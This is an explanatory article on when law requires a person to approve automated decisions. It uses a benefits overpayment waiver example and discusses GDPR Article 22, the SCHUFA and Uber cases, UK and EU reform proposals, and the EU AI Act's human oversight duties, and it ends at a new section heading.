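# Mandatory human sign-off for value-laden AI decisions: where to draw the line between automated and human judgement

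## What is human sign-off, and what makes a factor value-laden or contested?

Mandatory human sign-off is a legal requirement that a person approve an automated system's output before it takes effect as a decision. Suppose a benefits agency finds 10,000 overpayments each year. Claimants must normally repay the money, but the agency may waive repayment if the claimant was not at fault and repayment would cause undue hardship. The agency has software that can process a file and produce an answer of "waive" or "recover". If the agency sends the claimant a decision based on that answer with no meaningful human involvement, the decision is solely automated. If an official must approve the answer before the decision is sent, the agency has human sign-off. Software that only scores cases or makes recommendations, while an official takes the decision, is called decision support.

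Real waiver rules look much like this one. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, waives a debt if the person was not at fault and a second ground holds, for instance that recovery would be "against equity and good conscience" (*Waiver Basics*, 2026). The phrase "undue hardship" comes from the Government of Canada's *Employment Insurance Regulations* (1996), which allow the unemployment benefit commission to write off a debt on that ground alone, without any finding about fault.

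### The parts of a waiver decision

The software has to deal with different kinds of questions. For example, a claimant might start a part-time job in March and keep receiving her full benefit until June, so that she now owes €1,800. The amount and the dates are recorded facts. If the records contain mistakes, the agency needs better records.

Whether she would actually repay is a prediction. The Canadian regulations have two of these right beside undue hardship: the commission may also write off a debt that it considers uncollectable, or one that would likely cost at least as much to collect as it would bring in. Nobody can look up the answer on the day. Still, the agency can find out how good its predictions are by waiting and counting, at least for the debts it tries to collect. (For a waived debt, nobody ever learns whether the money would have come in.)

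The waiver rule's terms "fault" and "undue hardship", by contrast, seem to both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call such words "thick", and the standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* include "cruel" and "selfish". Someone who calls an act selfish is criticising it, but the word fits only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. Similarly, an official who finds the claimant at fault describes what she did (for example, she told the agency about the job in June, not March) and also judges that she ought to have done better. Hardship is undue when it is more than she should have to bear.

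Agencies try to specify the descriptive half. NELP (2023), from the National Employment Law Project, a US workers' advocacy group, reports that states typically find an overpayment to be without fault when its cause was outside the worker's control, such as an error by the agency or the employer. On hardship, the Social Security Administration's *When would overpayment recovery defeat the purpose of the title VIII program?*, a rule about a benefit for certain veterans, ties the waiver to whether recovery would take income the person needs for "ordinary and necessary living expenses". A companion rule, *When would overpayment recovery be against equity and good conscience?*, covers people who left themselves worse off by relying on the payment. Its example is a person who, after being told they were eligible, signed a lease at $15 a month more than their old rent. These rules leave an official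 less to evaluate, but the official may still have to decide, for example, whether a car is an ordinary and necessary expense for someone who works nights.

Suppose everyone accepts that the claimant was not at fault and that repayment would cause her undue hardship. The agency still has discretion, meaning it can choose among several lawful outcomes, because the rule in the example uses the word "may". It can weigh her hardship against the public money it would give up, and perhaps against fairness to people who repaid their debts. Canadian law separates this weighing from the earlier steps. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Giang v. Canada (Attorney General)*, a summary of a court case over a $16,115 debt, the debtor must meet one of the conditions for relief before any discretion to write off the debt arises. The American policy has no such second step on its face, since the Social Security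 Administration "will waive" recovery once both conditions hold. Any weighing there presumably happens when officials interpret phrases like "equity and good conscience". Even in the example, some weighing may happen earlier, because an official can hardly call a hardship undue without some idea of what would justify it.

### Value-laden and contested factors

A factor is value-laden if nobody can settle it without judging what is fair, good or important. Fault, undue hardship and the final weighing are value-laden, while the size of the debt and the likelihood of repayment are not. A contested factor is a value-laden factor on which informed people disagree even when they agree on the facts.

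That definition implies a test for whether two officials who disagree about the claimant differ over facts or values. The test is whether they would still disagree if they knew every fact that bears on her case, including facts no real file would contain, such as what she understood when she read the reporting instructions, what she will earn next year, and what she will go without if the agency takes €100 a month. If they would then agree, their dispute was about facts. If one would still want to waive the debt and the other to recover it, they disagree about values.

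The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, two researchers agree that one treatment may cure one disease and another treatment a second disease, but disagree about which to fund with limited money. Neither has a false belief for the other to correct. Stevenson thought that most moral disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. When a union and a company argue about wages, they may differ over how far the cost of living has risen and also over whether the company ought to pay more. Disputes about overpayments are likely to be mixed too, so the test is how much disagreement remains once the officials agree on the facts, such as whether the claimant will lose her flat.

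Philosophers sometimes use a more demanding standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in ideal circumstances, where nobody lacks evidence, reasons poorly or is biased. How much real disagreement is radical is disputed. Many disagreements rest on different beliefs about non-moral facts, such as the effects of the death penalty, and self-interest or a lack of reflection may explain others. A factor can be contested in the sense above without meeting this standard. Two officials who know all the facts may still disagree because one of them has never thought hard about the question, leaving their agency with a disagreement that more evidence won't resolve. The definition also leaves open whether there is a right answer, so one of the officials may be mistaken about what is fair.

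"Contested" also has a stronger sense in philosophy. Gallie (1955), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some concepts inevitably lead to endless disputes about their proper use, which respectable arguments and evidence sustain but no argument can resolve. Disputes about "fault" in a benefits rule need not be that intractable, and the disagreement may be quite narrow. Seethaler, in *Faultless Persistent and Deep Moral Disagreement*, describes people who share a background of values but still disagree because they weigh those values differently. This is probably the usual situation in a benefits office, where everyone cares about both hardship and the use of public money.

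There is some sign of such disagreement between jurisdictions. NELP notes that New Hampshire waives an overpayment on a finding of no fault, without requiring hardship, whereas in Canada hardship alone can be enough. NELP also finds that US states with similar statutory wording often reach different results, because their agencies have broad discretion in defining and applying the terms. This variation is roughly what one would expect if fault and hardship were contested, but it does not prove that they are, since some of it could come from different local facts or budgets.

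A value-laden factor can be uncontested. That cruelty is bad is a value judgement, but informed people do not disagree about it. Similarly, if the claimant reported her wages correctly and on time and a clerk then typed in the wrong figure, "she was not at fault" is an evaluation of her conduct, but hardly anyone would reject it. A dispute can also be bitter and last for months without any disagreement about values. If the claimant says she earned €600 in March and her employer's return lists €900, both sides may feel strongly, but a bank statement would settle the matter. So neither a heated dispute nor a moral word in the rule shows that a factor is contested. It is easier to sort factors this way in a finished case than in advance, when the agency has to write instructions for cases it has not yet seen.

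### Where a person can act

People can enter the agency's process at four points. The first is when they choose the rules, before the software handles any case. They might decide, for example, that the software should waive every debt below a fixed amount. Both real schemes have similar rules. The Canadian commission may write off debts that total no more than $100 if the debtor is neither on benefit nor making regular repayments, and the US agency has an "administrative tolerance" for overpayments too small to be worth pursuing.

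Sign-off comes later, in each case. With 10,000 cases a year and about 250 working days, the agency's officials would have to approve 40 cases a day. Canada has a version of this arrangement without the software. Under the Government of Canada's *Digest of Benefit Entitlement Principles Chapter 20*, the tax agency assesses the debtor's finances and recommends whether to write off the debt, and the commission then decides. If a program replaced the tax agency, its recommendation would have no effect until a person accepted it.

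A person can also monitor the system as it runs, checking samples or overall figures and stepping in when something seems wrong. After the decision, the agency can have an official review the case at the claimant's request. This takes much less labour than sign-off, because officials see only the cases of claimants who ask. Human oversight, in its broad sense, covers all the ways people monitor, correct or stop a system, including sign-off.

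### Being part of the decision and being able to correct it

Writers commonly describe a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use both phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose to define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop, and has a constitutive role, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, and has a corrective role, if the process produces decisions by default but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

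Whether the official's role is constitutive or corrective depends on what happens when she is off sick. If the letters stay unsent, her role is constitutive. If they go out as usual, it is corrective. Mandatory sign-off therefore puts a person in the loop even when approval has become routine, because an official who clicks "approve" on all 40 cases without reading them can still stop the letters by not clicking. A right of veto is corrective. For example, the agency might hold each day's letters overnight so that an official can pull any she objects to, then post the rest in the morning. She may see exactly the same files as under sign-off, but a letter now goes out if she does nothing. Baum and Laux treat this as a change in the kind of role the human has, whereas an older scale of automation levels puts the two arrangements next to each other, as though a veto merely gave the machine a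 little more authority.

They also divide corrective roles by timing. Synchronous correction can change an individual decision before it takes effect, as with the overnight hold. Asynchronous correction comes afterwards and changes how the system will treat later cases. For example, an official reads through last month's refusals, finds that the software has been too hard on people with irregular wages, and has it adjusted. In anticipatory correction, before the system runs, a person sets limits on what it may do. Choosing the agency's waiver rules can count as anticipatory correction if officials can look at the results and revise the rules; otherwise, the choice is just part of the design.

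Review on request has no separate name in the taxonomy and fits it a little awkwardly. The reviewer is corrective with respect to the original decision, since a refusal stands if nobody complains. But she changes the outcome of the same case after it has taken effect, which neither synchronous nor asynchronous correction quite covers. If the review is treated as a separate decision process, she is constitutive of it. Baum and Laux accept that the label depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its route unaided, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for route choice.

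Baum and Laux's second dimension is how the official forms her view, which her causal position does not determine. If she reads the bank statements herself and considers the software's score alongside them, she and the software are complementary, because she could in principle have reached the same judgement without it. In a hybrid arrangement, her judgement could not have had the same content without the system, as with a surgeon who sees the boundaries of tissue through a digital overlay. The difference is one of degree. An official who has spent years thinking about households in terms of the software's hardship categories may have moved partway towards the hybrid end, whether she approves every case or only monitors them.

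Baum and Laux use "human oversight" more narrowly than most, to mean a corrective role held by someone prepared and able to intervene. They read the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as pointing to a constitutive role, and that of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as pointing to a corrective one.

### What brings the duty into play

Laws that require human involvement use three triggers. The first is the effect on the person. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the duty depends on how seriously a solely automated decision affects somebody. The second is the field of use. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that the AI Act makes human oversight mandatory for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what people use the system for. The third is the kind of judgement the decision requires, so software may apply a fixed rule while an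 official keeps the discretionary choices. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) locates much of the human element in legal decision-making in those choices.

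## When does GDPR Article 22 require a human in the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, income or reliability. Unless one of three exceptions applies, an organisation that wants to take such a decision has to involve a person, so Article 22 works as a sign-off requirement, though it doesn't use that term.

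In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has complained. A "right not to be subject" to something might sound like a right that the claimant has to assert, but the court rejected that reading, which would have let the benefits agency automate everything until somebody objected.

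### The three conditions

The prohibition covers only decisions, a term the GDPR doesn't define. Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. In the agency, a letter telling the claimant to repay €1,800 is plainly a decision. An internal note that her file is incomplete probably isn't, unless it automatically triggers something, such as a stop on her payments.

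Article 22 also requires the decision to be solely automated. Regulators require human involvement to be meaningful, so Article 22 still applies to the letter if an official merely presses "send".

Finally, the effect must be serious enough. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties, and the guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the grant or denial of a statutory benefit as an example. A "similarly significant" effect does not change the person's legal position but matters about as much, like losing the chance of a job. The effect need not be bad. The EU's parallel directive on police data refers to an "adverse" legal effect, but Article 22 omits that word, so its wording covers a letter waiving the debt as well as one recovering it.

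None of these conditions concerns the kind of judgement the decision requires. Suppose claimants have 30 days to request a waiver, one request arrives on day 34, and the software refuses it. Comparing two dates requires no judgement about fairness, but the refusal leaves the claimant owing €1,800, so Article 22 applies. Now suppose the software chooses which of two hardship files an official should read first, according to whose situation seems more pressing. That choice is value-laden and perhaps contested. But if the official will read both files by Thursday, the order has no significant effect on either claimant and Article 22 doesn't apply.

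### When the software may decide alone

An organisation may take a solely automated decision with serious effects if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A human must therefore review the decision if the person asks, but need not sign it off beforehand. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to the authorising law, but the Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that they must include the same rights.

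The benefits agency cannot rely on the contract exception, because its claimants' entitlements come from statute. Consent is unlikely to work either. Under the GDPR's recitals, consent given to a public authority is suspect because of the imbalance of power, and a claimant who hopes for a waiver is hardly free to refuse. The remaining exception requires an authorising law. If the legislature has passed one with adequate safeguards, the software may send all 10,000 decisions itself, including those that depend on fault and undue hardship. Otherwise, an official must be meaningfully involved in every decision, including the refusal on day 34.

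So Article 22 by itself does not require the agency to automate the decision about the deadline and leave the decision about hardship to an official. An authorising law could require this division, and some national laws do something similar.

A stricter rule applies to special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. Even under one of the three exceptions, a decision may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use, or the use is necessary for a substantial public interest on the basis of law. Both cases require suitable safeguards. The stricter rule matters for hardship decisions because people who cannot repay often explain that they are ill. If the software takes account of a line in the claimant's letter about the cost of her insulin, it is using health data. It may be just as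 hard to decide whether hardship is undue for a claimant who is short of money because she supports an unemployed brother, but her case falls under the ordinary rule.

### What the older laws covered

The first version of this rule, Article 2 of the French data protection law of 1978, had a different trigger. It applied to any decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour, regardless of how seriously the decision affected anyone. Public bodies and private organisations could not base such a decision solely on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. The rule for courts was stricter. Judges could not rely on that processing even in part, so human sign-off made no difference.

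Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, applied only if a decision had legal or significant effects and rested on processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Article 22 of the GDPR dropped the second requirement and mentions profiling only as one kind of automated processing ("including profiling"). Recital 71 still describes decisions that evaluate personal aspects, so an organisation could argue that the requirement still applies, but a recital isn't binding by itself.

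The refusal on day 34 assesses nobody's behaviour or personality, so the French law would not have covered it and the Directive probably would not have either. Article 22 does, and an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by pointing out that its software only compares dates. This is a real gain in protection, because someone can lose just as much through a crude rule as through a sophisticated profile.

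However, the French wording, unlike Article 22, gave some indication of what the person was there to do, which was to assess conduct that a profile could not be trusted to assess. If the deadline is absolute, an official who has to approve the refusal on day 34 can check that the post room stamped the right date, but has no discretion to exercise. Article 22 also excludes evaluative decisions with small effects, which the 1978 law could cover.

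The older laws do not work as a test for value-laden factors, though. Creditworthiness is one of the Directive's examples, but it is largely a prediction, which a lender can check by waiting to see whether the borrower repays. Undue hardship is value-laden but reveals little about the claimant's personality. Fault comes closest to what the French legislators had in mind, because it is a judgement on conduct. But software that found claimants at fault whenever they reported a job more than a month late would apply a rule without profiling anyone, so the 1978 ban might not have covered it.

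### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, the company in the 2023 case (C-634/21), is Germany's main credit-information agency. It scores how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender turned down a loan applicant after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and erase some of it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

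The Court of Justice held that the score is a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bank could have an employee issue the refusal, which might take it outside Article 22, and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA would know, but it wouldn't owe the applicant the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, because it would not officially have made a decision.

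The ruling makes a nominal human step much less useful. If the bank's employee nearly always follows the score, SCHUFA has already taken a solely automated decision, and the employee's involvement does not help it. The Canadian write-off procedure, with its recommendation from the tax agency, has a similar structure. If a European tax agency's software produced a hardship score and benefit officials almost always followed it, the tax agency might be taking automated decisions. That would extend the ruling, because the Court of Justice was dealing with contracts. When the deciding agency's own software produces the score, there is no third party, and the more direct question is whether the officials' involvement is meaningful.

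The judgment gives no figure for "strongly", and a rate of agreement alone would not show how strongly officials rely on the software. Officials who follow it in 97% of cases may be deferring to it, or they may be reading every file and finding that the software is usually right. The remedy also has a practical problem, because a person at SCHUFA can recheck the score and correct an error in the data, but only the lender can grant the loan.

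### The Uber fine

The largest penalty for automated decisions so far is the €824,990,000 fine against Uber, which the Dutch data protection authority announced in August 2026 in a case about drivers who lost access to their work. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, had brought a collective complaint to the French authority, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the complaints came from 171 drivers and the case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring data outside the EU, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

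Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, lists among the grounds for suspicion taking unnecessary detours that inflated the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them. Low customer ratings led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the low ratings persisted. The Dutch authority found that these decisions involved no human intervention. As the CNIL explains, the decisions significantly affected drivers because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money through the platform. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions.

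Deciding whether a detour suggests fraud or just a way round roadworks takes interpretation, while checking an average rating against a minimum is arithmetic. The authority treated both as automated decisions because both cut off a driver's income. The 1995 Directive might well have covered both too, since its examples included reliability and performance at work. Perhaps more strikingly, even temporary suspensions counted, though the driver might soon be back at work.

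Uber disputes much of this. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It also said that it had never automated permanent deactivation, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. Uber called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, which also explains its size.

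Uber also pointed out that its drivers can dispute a suspension. Under Article 22, such review on request is sufficient only if an exception allowed the automated suspension. Otherwise, a person had to be involved before the driver lost access. An Amsterdam appeal court had already ruled in 2023 on similar decisions by Uber and a competitor, Ola. By October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board, Uber had stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. No court had given a final ruling by then.

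### The British replacement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 in its version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but later replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, an organisation may generally take significant decisions by solely automated means if it provides safeguards. It must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated when there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

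A rule close to the old prohibition still applies to special categories of data. Article 22B requires either explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a decision that is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

A British benefits agency could therefore automate the refusal on day 34. It could also automate many findings of undue hardship without a law specifically authorising automated decisions, though it would still need an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Article 22B would apply to the claimant who mentions her insulin. Whether an official must approve a decision beforehand now depends largely on whether the software used sensitive data.

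The main argument for this approach is that it gives officials more time for the claimants who have something to say. Under universal sign-off, many of the 40 decisions that officials approve each day will be as mechanical as the missed deadline. The drawback is that the claimant has to understand the letter, realise that the outcome might be wrong and ask for a person, possibly while she is ill or already behind with the rent. Universal sign-off also covers people who never ask. That matters less if the people who ask are the ones the software has treated badly, but there is no obvious reason to expect a close match.

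### The European Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published that November as part of the Digital Omnibus package, would have changed Article 22 less radically. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft circulated among the member states in February, sets out the Commission's wording. That wording replaces the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three familiar situations of contract, law and consent. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

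The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty. An accompanying recital would have clarified that an organisation may automate a contractual decision even if a human could also make it, and that the organisation should use the less intrusive automated solution when several are equally effective.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, opposed the change. Its *Beyond Simplification* argues that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Automated decisions could then become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention might become a formality.

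The point about permission seems the weaker part of the case. "Forbidden except in three situations" and "allowed only in three situations" permit the same decisions if the situations are the same. The wording could still influence a court, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The Commission proposed to replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, so the right to obtain human intervention and the stricter rule on sensitive data would have stayed the same.

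The new test of necessity is a more substantial change. At present, an online lender that wants to rely on the contract exception has to explain why software must decide applications alone if its staff could read them. The 2018 guidelines accept that a very large volume of applications may justify this, but they also treat automation as unnecessary if effective and less intrusive means exist. Under the Commission's text, the availability of a human would no longer count against the lender, because the recital would have it compare automated solutions only with each other. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy officer at EDRi, objects that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the business model relies on it.

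The Commission's position also has some merit. If an organisation hired enough staff, a person could in principle take almost any decision that software takes, so a strict reading of the current test would leave the contract exception with hardly any use. This would not affect the benefits agency, which has no contract with its claimants and would need an authorising law under either wording.

The member states did not initially accept the amendment to Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the Council's February text deleted both the amendment and its recital, which would leave the article as it is. Negotiations on the rest continued, and by June the draft mandate in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) included amendments to fourteen articles of the GDPR.

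The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The amendments listed in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and in law firm Lewis Silkin's November summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), include no change to Article 22. This suggests that the deletion survived, though a summary may omit some amendments.

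The European Parliament must adopt its own position before talks with the Council can begin, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, and it had not done so by late October. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the privacy group noyb's assessment that most members of the centre-right European People's Party tend to favour looser digital rules, while the centre-left has pushed to keep the existing ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. National leaders want agreement on the whole package by the end of 2026. The Commission's version of Article 22 could return in the talks between Parliament and the Council, but the 2016 wording applies until a new regulation takes effect.

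## What does the EU AI Act require of human oversight?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, bases its duties on the field in which an organisation uses a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies according to how seriously a decision affects someone. Annex III of the Act lists eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each field it names particular uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness or helping a judge apply the law to a case. A system meant for one of these uses is normally "high-risk", and people must be able to oversee it.

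The benefits agency's work is on the list. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) mention people who have to repay excess benefits. A waiver is a decision not to reclaim, so software that outputs "waive" or "recover" almost certainly falls under point 5(a). A software company might compare a waiver to tax remission, which the Commission excludes because it is not a benefit as such, but the debt here exists only because the agency is reclaiming a benefit.

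The Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to generate an output. Under Recital 12, software that only executes rules written by people is not an AI system. The program that refuses the waiver request on day 34 is probably outside the Act. A hand-written rule that finds claimants at fault for reporting a job more than a month late is probably outside it too, even though the rule settles a value-laden question. A model that learned to make the same finding from past decisions would be high-risk.

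### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 puts its duties mainly on the provider, the organisation that builds the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 4 of the consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to do five things:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. An official might need to know that the software has seen few self-employed claimants, and to notice if refusals double in a week.
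- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it. The Act stresses this for systems that give recommendations to a human decision-maker.
- Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows 0.7, the official has to know whether that is a probability of repayment or a measure of hardship.
- Decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
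- Intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

The provider has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 has no test for when oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it an open challenge to define when overseers recognise automation bias or understand a system's limits well enough. An official could pass a course on automation bias and still follow the software in all 40 cases she handles each day. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, adds that a regulator can observe whether an organisation assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor proxy for whether the person could step in.

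### What the agency must do

The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority could be the hardest of these to supply. An official who needs her manager's permission each time she overrides the software's answer arguably doesn't have that authority.

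No provision of the AI Act states outright that deployers must oversee their systems. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło calls this an essential defect of the Act. Read literally, Article 26 governs who carries out any oversight but does not require the deployer to have any.

Wojdyło rejects that reading, for good reasons. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, so a deployer that follows the instructions has to apply them. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess their system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they will implement oversight, which would be strange if oversight were voluntary. The argument from the instructions is weaker if the provider's instructions lack proper oversight measures.

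### Does anyone have to approve each decision?

The EU AI Act generally does not require a person to sign off on each decision. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but someone can have that ability without using it or looking at most of the cases. One of the European Commission's examples of a high-risk system checks applications for social benefits against external databases and generates the eligibility decision itself. The Commission also explains that classifying a system as high-risk does not forbid its use. The Act therefore usually requires only what Baum and Laux call a corrective role for the human overseer.

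That role may have to come closer to sign-off when the agency cannot undo a mistake. Wojdyło imagines software that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes anyone it flags for cheating. A wrongly removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, so Wojdyło thinks a person must be able to examine each removal before it happens. Where the deployer can reverse the output, he would accept later checks on selected cases, perhaps only those that people challenge, though he recommends periodically testing other cases too.

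The agency can withdraw a demand for €1,800 and refund whatever it has collected, but the refund may come too late. If the agency starts taking €100 a month from a claimant who was barely paying her rent, she may lose her flat before anyone looks at her complaint. On Wojdyło's approach, the agency would then have a strong reason either to check hardship cases beforehand or to delay collection until the time for a challenge has passed. Delaying collection would be much cheaper than having officials read 10,000 files, but it wouldn't help a claimant who never complains.

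### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring true sign-off. It covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces, gait or other features with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

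The two people who must confirm a biometric match have to establish a fact, namely whether the man on the camera is the man in the database. They may disagree about a blurred image, but a sharper one would settle the matter. The Act's strictest approval requirement is therefore meant to catch errors. The European Commission justifies the high-risk label for these systems partly by the danger that technical inaccuracies will produce biased and discriminatory results. Two separate checks make sense for that purpose, since the second person may notice what the first one missed. But the Act does not require even one person to approve the value judgement that a claimant's hardship is not "undue".

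The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, and it covers fields in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. Article 26(10) keeps a weaker safeguard for recorded footage, under which police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

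Wojdyło finds one other provision in the Act that requires active human involvement. This provision bans certain profiling-based predictions that a person will commit a crime, but permits systems that support a human assessment.

### Clerical work and judgement

Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, lets a provider exempt a system in a listed field from the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions. The first three cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work for an assessment, or improve the result of a completed human activity. The fourth covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, so long as they are not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register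 the system. A system that profiles people cannot be exempted.

The agency could probably use several exempt tools. The European Commission treats scanning documents, filing them in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates as narrow procedural tasks. A tool that shows an official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, because it gives general information and doesn't evaluate the case. Another tool could check finished decisions for differences between similar claimants, but it would lose its exemption if it also evaluated the personal characteristics of the officials who made them.

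A system is not narrowly procedural if it makes a "value judgement" of data that matter to the decision. The Commission's examples are labelling material "useful" or "less useful" and giving it a score or rank. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case is not preparatory either. The software that recommends "waive" or "recover" is therefore high-risk even if an official takes every decision. It also profiles the claimant if it evaluates her economic situation or reliability.

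Article 6(3) is the Act's own attempt to separate clerical work from judgement. The test is whether the output materially influences the decision, not whether the factors involved are factual or value-laden. A score for how likely the claimant is to repay is a prediction, yet the Commission would not call it a narrow procedural task. An accurate figure can influence a decision as easily as an opinion about fairness can.

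An AI system can influence a decision without recommending anything, and that influence can be hard to see. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided that she must review the relevant information in the reports herself. But summarising also means selecting the more useful information. If the summary omits the cost of the claimant's insulin and the official only skims the originals, the system has shaped her decision.

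The proviso about the official's own review is also hard to reconcile with another part of the Commission's draft, which says that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. Such involvement can help show that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or merely an improvement, but a provider can't escape the high-risk class just by requiring it.

Under the Commission's general position, software that recommends whether to waive the debt stays high-risk even when the official is free to reject every recommendation. Bauer's summary of the draft could suggest otherwise, because it says that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. If the official is not free to reject the recommendations, there is also a problem under Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to override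 the output.

CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, thinks the draft is inconsistent on this point. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*, it objects that some examples wrongly suggest human oversight can remove a system from the high-risk class, and it wants more attention to automation bias. The medical summaries seem open to that objection.

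The European Commission may still change the examples. It published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, and its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft in early September. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission is due to adopt them by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

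### Why judges and not benefits officials?

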